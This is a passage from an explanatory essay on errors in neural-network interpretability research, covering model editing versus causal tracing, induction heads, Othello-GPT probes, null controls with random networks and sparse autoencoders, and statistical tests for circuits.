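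They tested this by trying to rewrite an entry in the table. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory that turns a key vector (the subject) into a value vector (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, one finds the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

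where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the new fact is in place. Among all the matrices that satisfy this condition, $\hat{W}$ is the one that least disturbs the values for other typical keys.

On 7,500 test facts, the edited model ranked the new answer above the original almost every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. It still ranked the right answer higher for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 40.4%. After an edit that moved Pierre Curie's work to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor. Edits also generalised best when made in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject,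 the location causal tracing had indicated. Two quite different methods agreed, and Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it held for individual facts. If tracing shows where to edit, then an edit in layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places in layer 6. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

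$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13 in layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that editors normally change, yet edits to those facts still succeeded.

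ROME's average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there may have been little left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation remained to be explained.

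Meng and colleagues had already suggested a possible reason for this, conjecturing that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit in layer 6 shows that the layer can hold the fact but doesn't show that the model stored it there before the edit. Hase and colleagues add that an edit in one layer may override what several other layers contribute to the residual stream.

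ROME still works, and Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal what the MLP layers do at the last token of a subject. Their result removes successful editing as evidence that tracing finds the right place, because the place where a model carries a piece of information need not be the best place to change it. It doesn't show that tracing finds the wrong place, and they tested only short English prompts and two fairly small models. Researchers have gone on using tracing to choose where to edit. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), for example, the experimenters edited the first MLP layer of a two-layer toy model because tracing gave it the higher score.

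### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models predict text better when they have more context, and they can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call both abilities in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might cause most of it. These heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit, continue repeated patterns. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they attend to the earlier "sat" and raise its logit.

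Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning using the model's loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Their score was the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the extra context improved the model's predictions more.

They supported this with six arguments and a study of 34 models over the course of training. Induction heads form during a short period early in training, and the models acquire most of their in-context learning in the same period. When the team changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The team also found heads that copied literal sequences and seemed to do more abstract matching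 as well, so induction heads could plausibly explain more than simple repetition.

Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and rated it as causal for small models but only correlational for large ones. They also pointed out that other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples. But induction heads became the prevailing explanation of few-shot learning too, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025).

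Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector (FV) heads, which other researchers had described in 2023 and 2024. The output of an FV head seems to summarise the task that the examples demonstrate. To find such heads, one first averages a head's activation over many prompts that demonstrate a task correctly. One then takes prompts in which the example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate anything, and inserts the average. The head's FV score is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

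$$S_{FV} = P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{shuffled prompt, average inserted}) - P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{shuffled prompt})$$

Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of the attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, which at first seemed to support the older view. However, induction heads are hard to separate from function vector (FV) heads. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both scores, but in most models a typical FV head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and vice versa. Removing a model's strongest induction heads will therefore probably remove some heads that also carry information about the task.

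The team repeated the ablations but left the top 2% of FV heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally, so findings from the small models, where detailed causal work had been possible, were unreliable evidence about the large ones.

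The ranking reversed under Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement mainly to the two groups measuring different things under the name "in-context learning".

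Induction heads therefore remain a real mechanism that helps models predict long texts. They may also matter for few-shot learning in a way that ablating a fully trained model can't reveal. Yin and Steinhardt followed the training of seven models and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, at about the time few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function vector (FV) heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had begun as induction heads, but no FV heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that models need the simpler mechanism to learn the more complex one, and suggest removing induction heads during training to test this.

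Olsson and colleagues' full proposal included circuits that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, but Yin and Steinhardt's induction score uses repeated sequences of random tokens, so it detects only exact matching. A head that did only the looser matching would score low on induction and might even count as an FV head. The ablations are therefore good evidence against the claim that exact copying drives few-shot learning in large models, but weaker evidence against the broader proposal.

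### A network that tracks a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. The training data contained no board positions or rules, but the network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The team wanted to know whether the network represented the state of the board internally.

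Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one additional nonlinear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, but on an untrained network they did hardly better than the linear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that the representation is essentially nonlinear.

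They had good reasons to believe this. They used the untrained network as a control, and they also adjusted the trained network's activations, guided by the nonlinear probe, until the probe's output was a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game.

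In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels. (Wattenberg had also worked on the original study.) They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

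A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m = 1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $b = 1$ if black is about to move and $b = -1$ if white is. The disc is black exactly when $mb = 1$. Suppose that the network encodes $m$ and $b$ along separate directions, and that a linear probe calls the disc black when $\alpha m + \beta b + \gamma$ is positive. To be right in both cases where the disc is black, it needs

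$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0$$

Adding these gives $\gamma > 0$. The two cases where the disc is white require $\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0$ and $-\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0$, which add up to $\gamma < 0$, so no linear probe can satisfy all four conditions. A nonlinear probe can, because it can compute the product $mb$. On this account, the nonlinearity was in the translation from the network's variable to the researchers' variable, which the nonlinear probe performed.

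Nanda and colleagues could also intervene more simply, by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for the original method. The original method's success showed that the network uses information about the board, but it gave no reason to prefer a nonlinear description over a linear one. Researchers also dispute whether interventions on directions can mislead in other ways. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in such patching. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) attribute the illusion to choices in training and evaluation.

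Later work strengthened the central claim that the network tracks the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. It reports accuracies up to 99% with an unsupervised method and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

The linear account is incomplete too. If the network worked out its moves from the board, the correct board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were readable first. Changing the board representation still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network was still using it. They suggest that the network also has simpler circuits for the endgame, when almost any empty square may be a legal move, but they did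 not identify these circuits.

### Four kinds of error

Each case illustrates a different way of going from a sound observation to a claim that it does not support.

| Kind of error | Sound observation | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data | On Quora questions, neuron 221 is most active for questions about songs | Neuron 221 encodes song titles |
| Location taken for function | Restoring activations in certain MLP layers restores a fact | Those layers are the place to change that fact |
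| One contributor taken for the whole | Induction heads help models use earlier text | Induction heads are the main source of few-shot learning |
| Wrong variable | Linear probes can't read "black" or "white" | The network does not encode the board linearly |

An explanation can involve several of these errors at once. The claim about induction heads overstated the role of one contributor, and it also relied on small models, a form of narrow data. Its measure of loss was a wrong variable for the behaviour rather than the network, because that measure does not track few-shot accuracy.

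Varying something that the first analysis had held fixed, such as the source of the sentences or the labels on the discs, exposed the problems with these explanations. More evidence of the same kind would not have done so. Further Quora questions would probably have turned up more songs, and a larger nonlinear probe might have decoded black and white even more accurately. Hase and colleagues needed no new type of measurement, since they only had to stop averaging over facts.

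Re-examining an explanation doesn't always settle whether it is right. For example, researchers have published conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. When re-examination does settle the question, the amount of the original claim that survives varies widely. Nothing remained of the claim about neuron 221 after it was checked on a second body of text, because the song label was the entire claim. In the Othello-GPT case, only the word "nonlinear" had to be replaced, which made the rest of the claim easier to test.

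## Would the method report a mechanism where none exists?

Annotators found the random directions in BERT as easy to label as real neurons, which exposed a weakness in the labelling method. Researchers can make this kind of comparison deliberately, before they publish an explanation, by using a null control. They run the same analysis on a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights, and check whether it still yields an explanation.

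### The salmon in the scanner

The most famous null control comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead fish in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. The analysis divided the scan into small blocks called voxels and tested whether each one's signal differed between photographs and rest. Bennett and colleagues report in the full article that a common threshold (p < 0.001) produced an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

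A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. If none of them responds to the photographs, about 130 will pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance, on average. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Every major software package included such a correction, but 67 of the 260 studies the team checked in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008 had not used one.

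*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent for neural networks. The experimenters gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes correlations like these, as it did for the salmon. It doesn't help when an effect is far larger than chance but no larger than the same effect in a random network. Collecting more data would only make such an effect more statistically significant.

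### Early controls for saliency maps and probes

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and checked whether the highlighted parts changed. They use the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to illustrate why the parts should change. Its gradient-based explanation is the weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones.

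The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps turned out not to depend on the network's weights or training data. If a random network produces the same outline of a bird as a trained one, the outline can't explain why the trained network answered "bird", even if it looks convincing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this test's result depends on the images. The experimenters built images containing two objects and trained each network to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from those for a random network. When an image has only one object, a correct map and an uninformative one may both highlight it, so a method can fail a null control even when its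 maps are correct.

Probes have a different weakness. A probe may be accurate because the activations contain a property, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise the answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on a control task with random answers. If the real task is to say whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on, the control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. They call the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity:

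$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, although the two were similarly accurate on this task. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's success reflects the activations.

Control tasks assume that the activations contain no information about the random tags. This assumption can fail because if "dog" always has the same tag, any activation that identifies the word also determines its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but other experiments in the same study suggested the opposite.

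A better control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can use position alone. Another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this second control, so they used information besides position. The average margin in AUROC was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random successful activation above a random failed one, and guessing scores 0.5.

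### A randomisation test, step by step

Running the method on one random network gives a rough comparison, and running it on several gives a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that works for probes, circuits and most other methods.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Create $B$ null networks, for instance by giving the same architecture new random weights $B$ times.
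3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null network, including any training or searching, and record the scores.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$ and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the null networks, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, about 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100.

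In an invented example, a probe for a yes-or-no property is right 80% of the time on the trained network. On 20 random networks it averages 74%, and its best score is 76%. None of the random networks reaches 80%, so $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the probe beats guessing by 30 percentage points and the random-network average by only 6, so four fifths of its gain over guessing did not depend on training the network. A paper that reported only "80%, against 50% by chance" would be accurate but misleading.

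The p-value threshold also has to account for the number of tests. If the researcher tests all 12 layers of a network and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive, a simple correction requires $p \le 0.05/12$ for each layer. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 null networks, so 20 are too few.

The experimenters ran the test with 100 random versions of BERT. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random versions. The analysis therefore gave little evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. It doesn't show that BERT had learned nothing about it, since these are old probing tasks on a small model and later layers showed a rising trend for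 film reviews.

### Choosing a null

A network with entirely random weights lacks the claimed mechanism, but it also lacks everything else that training produces. Researchers can often learn more from a control that leaves more of the trained network intact.

| Null | What it preserves | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights everywhere | Architecture and input text | Whether the result requires any training |
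| New random weights except in the embeddings, the vectors that encode each token | Those vectors as well | Whether the result requires more than the trained embeddings |
| New random weights in one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Whether the result depends on individual neurons |
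| Shuffled labels | The activations | Whether the method can fit labels unrelated to the input |
| An early training checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Whether the result arose later in training |

An experiment on geography shows the value of a partial null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The embeddings alone gave an R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe accounts for, of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through layers with random weights lowered R² to about 0.38, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was highly significant, so the network does learn something about where places are. But most of the information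 the probe used was already in the embeddings, and a comparison with guessing would have credited all of it to the layers.

Some nulls are useless for some methods. If $R$ is a rotation, a linear probe with weights $w$ gives the same output on an activation $x$ as a probe with weights $Rw$ gives on $Rx$, because

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w\cdot x$$

A linear probe will do equally well before and after rotation (unless its training treats some axes differently from others). Equal performance therefore doesn't show whether the property is really there. Rotation is a good null for a claim about a single neuron, though, because it replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons.

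Computing time is rarely a good reason to leave out null controls. Shuffling labels or rotating stored activations doesn't require retraining the network, and 20 repetitions are enough for a single test at the 5% level.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which features a language model has. Researchers rely on indirect scores, and a common one measures how well a language model can describe each feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether such scores would fall when the network had learned nothing.

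They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. In one version, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third was the network before training. As a much harsher control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated.

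To score a feature, a language model read texts on which the feature was active and described it. The language model then judged, from the description, whether tokens marked in a text were where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the harsh control were close to chance. Trained and random networks also had similar reconstruction scores in many settings. The gap between them was wider in the smallest models. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences in one-layer language models and models of chess, so the failure is common but not universal.

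Heap and colleagues found that the features did differ in how widely their activity was spread across tokens. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful, whereas in trained networks the spread grew with depth. "Active on the word 'the'" is a correct description and earns a high score, but it reveals very little about what the network has learned. The score measured whether a feature was easy to describe, but researchers had taken it as evidence of more than that.

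The choice of random weights also mattered. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserved the scale of the weights. If so, a comparison with an untrained network may make a method look good partly because training makes some weights larger.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

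One can also keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does this after testing SAEs on artificial data with known features.

Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, matching how the data was made. To check whether an SAE had found a feature, the team found the SAE direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

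When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

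An SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct the activations fairly well. The team drew the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE could learn only those and approximate the rest with directions that match no single feature. The features it misses could include rare but important ones, such as one for deception.

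Korznikov and colleagues took real activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The team trained three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder fixed at random directions, and the second kept the encoder fixed at random values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

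These results are for layer 12 of Gemma, using BatchTopK with 160 active features. Probing means predicting a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from the single most informative feature. Causal editing means changing one fact about a subject (Paris is now in Japan) while leaving others unchanged (people there still speak French).

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
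|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90 on descriptions that a language model wrote and checked. About 30% of the random encoder's features also scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this by saying that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong. Their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. With three repetitions of each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The editing score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving everything else alone. An edit that did nothing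 would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second, so the random decoder's 0.55 is not impressive. In the other two layers the team studied, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' close match to them there is uninformative.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can turn towards it until their cosine is

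$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 is a strong resemblance. The team calculated that these directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

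The problem is still serious despite these objections. Scores for describing features and for probing hardly change when a large part of the SAE is random, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and recommend reporting the gap between a new SAE and each of the three baselines on every measure.

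### Searching many candidates

Chance is another explanation for the probing scores. The Gemma SAEs have 73,728 features each, so some will track any given concept by accident. If a researcher tests all of them against an irrelevant property at p < 0.001, about 74 will pass. The salmon's voxels posed the same problem, and the same remedies work, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

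Finding a circuit also involves searching through a very large number of possible subnetworks. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit. It should outperform the full model on about half the examples and underperform it on the other half (equivalence). After the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's (independence). Every connection in the circuit should matter (minimality).

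Removing any connection from a circuit changes the output a little, so a test of minimality, which checks for unnecessary connections, needs a null distribution for comparison. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the score changes. They repeat this many times to estimate how large a change to expect from removing an irrelevant connection. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't change the score significantly more than that, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

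Two circuits that people had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Among circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and one for comparing years passed none. The tests treat a circuit as ideal until the data show otherwise, so even a bad circuit can pass when there are too few examples.

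Shi and colleagues therefore added a test that a circuit passes only if it is shown to be more faithful than a stated share of random circuits. They report that the discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks, although they fail the ideal tests. But this comparison favours the circuit if someone found it by searching for high faithfulness, because the best result of a search will usually beat candidates that nobody selected. It would be fairer to repeat the search on each null network, as the randomisation test requires, and compare the original circuit with the best ones found there.

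People also search through time, by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this for experiments that score an explanation by intervening on the network. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

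of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this takes 738 tests. The guarantee fails if the researcher looks after every test, since each look is another chance to be fooled.

Asiaee restores it by dividing the permitted error among all possible looks. The look after test $n$ gets $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the experiment runs. Allowing the experiment to stop at any time widens the margin after 738 tests from 0.05 to about 0.11. A more elaborate method, based on betting against each possible value of the average, gives much narrower margins when the scores vary little. For circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the IOI task, 102 to 118 tests were enough with this method to certify that patching recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour, while the simpler method needed almost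 1,900 or more.

The framework also lets researchers concentrate tests on likely failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the tests they meant to run. If they compare $K$ circuits and report the best, they should allow each one an error probability of only $\delta/K$.

None of this makes the score more meaningful. A circuit containing only the three Name Mover Heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, and one with 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both figures are precise, but patching late heads also restores the effects of earlier ones. Asiaee states that the guarantee covers the estimate, not whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

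### When a random network contains real structure

A positive result on a random network isn't necessarily false, because language has structure before any network processes it, and random layers may preserve that structure. Words differ in frequency, and many concepts come up rarely and in recognisable contexts. A random linear map roughly preserves the distances between vectors, so if a probe can separate nouns from verbs in the embeddings, it can often still detect that information several random layers later.

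Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure in their inputs, or even amplify it. They give toy examples of both but don't settle which explains their results. On either account, an SAE trained on a random network could be describing something real about that network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise warns that the BERT layers that failed to beat the null may still contain information about parts of speech.

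Whether the positive result is an error therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. The activations may distinguish nouns from verbs in both networks, but the random network did not learn to do so, and the only evidence that the trained network did is its advantage over the random one. This also explains why the harsh control in the SAE experiments scored so poorly. It replaced each token with fresh noise, which removed the structure of the language, while random weights leave that structure in place.

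### What a passed null leaves open

If a result disappears when the weights are random, it depends on something the network learned, but there may be many ways to describe what that is. The nonlinear probes for Othello-GPT clearly passed this check, yet the researchers still drew the wrong conclusion about how the network represents the board. A random network doesn't track either "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours", so comparing the trained network with a random one can't show which description is right.

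Random heads were a similarly weak comparison for induction heads. In large models, the apparent importance of induction heads for few-shot learning shrank only when the ablations spared the function vector heads. A null is usually most informative when it preserves the best competing explanation.

Methods that use interventions still need null controls, since researchers have fitted causal abstractions to random networks too. Beating a null control doesn't show that an explanation is unique, because several incompatible circuits may beat it equally well. Null controls also measure only false alarms, so a method that never found anything would always pass. Measuring how often a method misses a real mechanism requires networks in which someone has built one.

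## Does a successful intervention prove the explanation?

Researchers also intervene on a network's activations and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, because beating a null control doesn't show how the network uses what it learned. A successful intervention proves that the output can depend on the activation, at least for the inputs and replacement values tested. But the output may not normally depend on that activation, or may depend on it in a different way than the explanation describes.

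### Necessary, sufficient or both

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit within it, and $M \setminus K$ the model without a set of parts $K$. For the IOI task, let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when everything outside $C$ is set to its average activation. Then $K$ is necessary to the extent that $F(M) - F(M \setminus K)$ is large, and $C$ is sufficient to the extent that $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$.

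A part can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, and vice versa. In the imaginary model with two identical circuits, either one can produce the behavior alone, so neither is necessary. If the model needed both, each would be necessary but not sufficient. A part may therefore be in use even if ablating it changes nothing, because another part may be enough on its own.

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria.

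| Criterion | What it requires | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small | 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56 |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$ | Up to 3.09, or 87% of 3.56 |
| Minimality | For every head $v$ in $C$, some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ makes $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ large | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

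Completeness means that removing the same components should affect the circuit and the full model equally. If removing the Name Mover Heads ruins the circuit but hardly affects the model, the circuit is missing a fallback that the model has. Minimality has to allow for fallbacks too. A head with a substitute may look useless until the substitute is also removed, so the formula removes $K$ first.

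A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could test completeness only on a sample. The gaps were small for ten random subsets and for each class of heads. The team then searched for subsets with large gaps by adding one head at a time to $K$, and found the gap of 3.09. Most of the sets from this search mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

Choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse explanation. The team also built a simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although a search for the removals that produced the largest gaps found similarly large ones in both circuits.

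### What the rest of the network does

When researchers ablate part of a network, they replace its activation with another value, which may never occur in normal operation. Suppose that an activation $x$ is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and that the next layer computes $x^2$. The output is always 1, so it makes no difference which value $x$ takes. But mean ablation replaces $x$ with its average, 0, which changes the output to 0 and makes $x$ look important. Using the value of $x$ from another input avoids this mistake, but the swapped activation and the unchanged ones around it may still form a combination that no input produces.

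The rest of the network may also compensate for an intervention, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 1.8 when it is missing. Ablating the head will then show an effect of only 0.2. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found such backup behaviour in large language models and named it the hydra effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* notes that, because of this effect, patching a whole component can fail to show that the component matters.

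Wang and colleagues used path patching to partly avoid the problem. They changed a head's contribution only on its direct routes to the output, so the change didn't reach any other attention head and no backup could respond to it. The three Name Mover Heads then stood out clearly. Path patching measures what a head contributes directly while the network runs normally, whereas ablation measures how much performance the network loses without it. The two measurements can differ greatly for a component that has a backup.

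### Causal scrubbing

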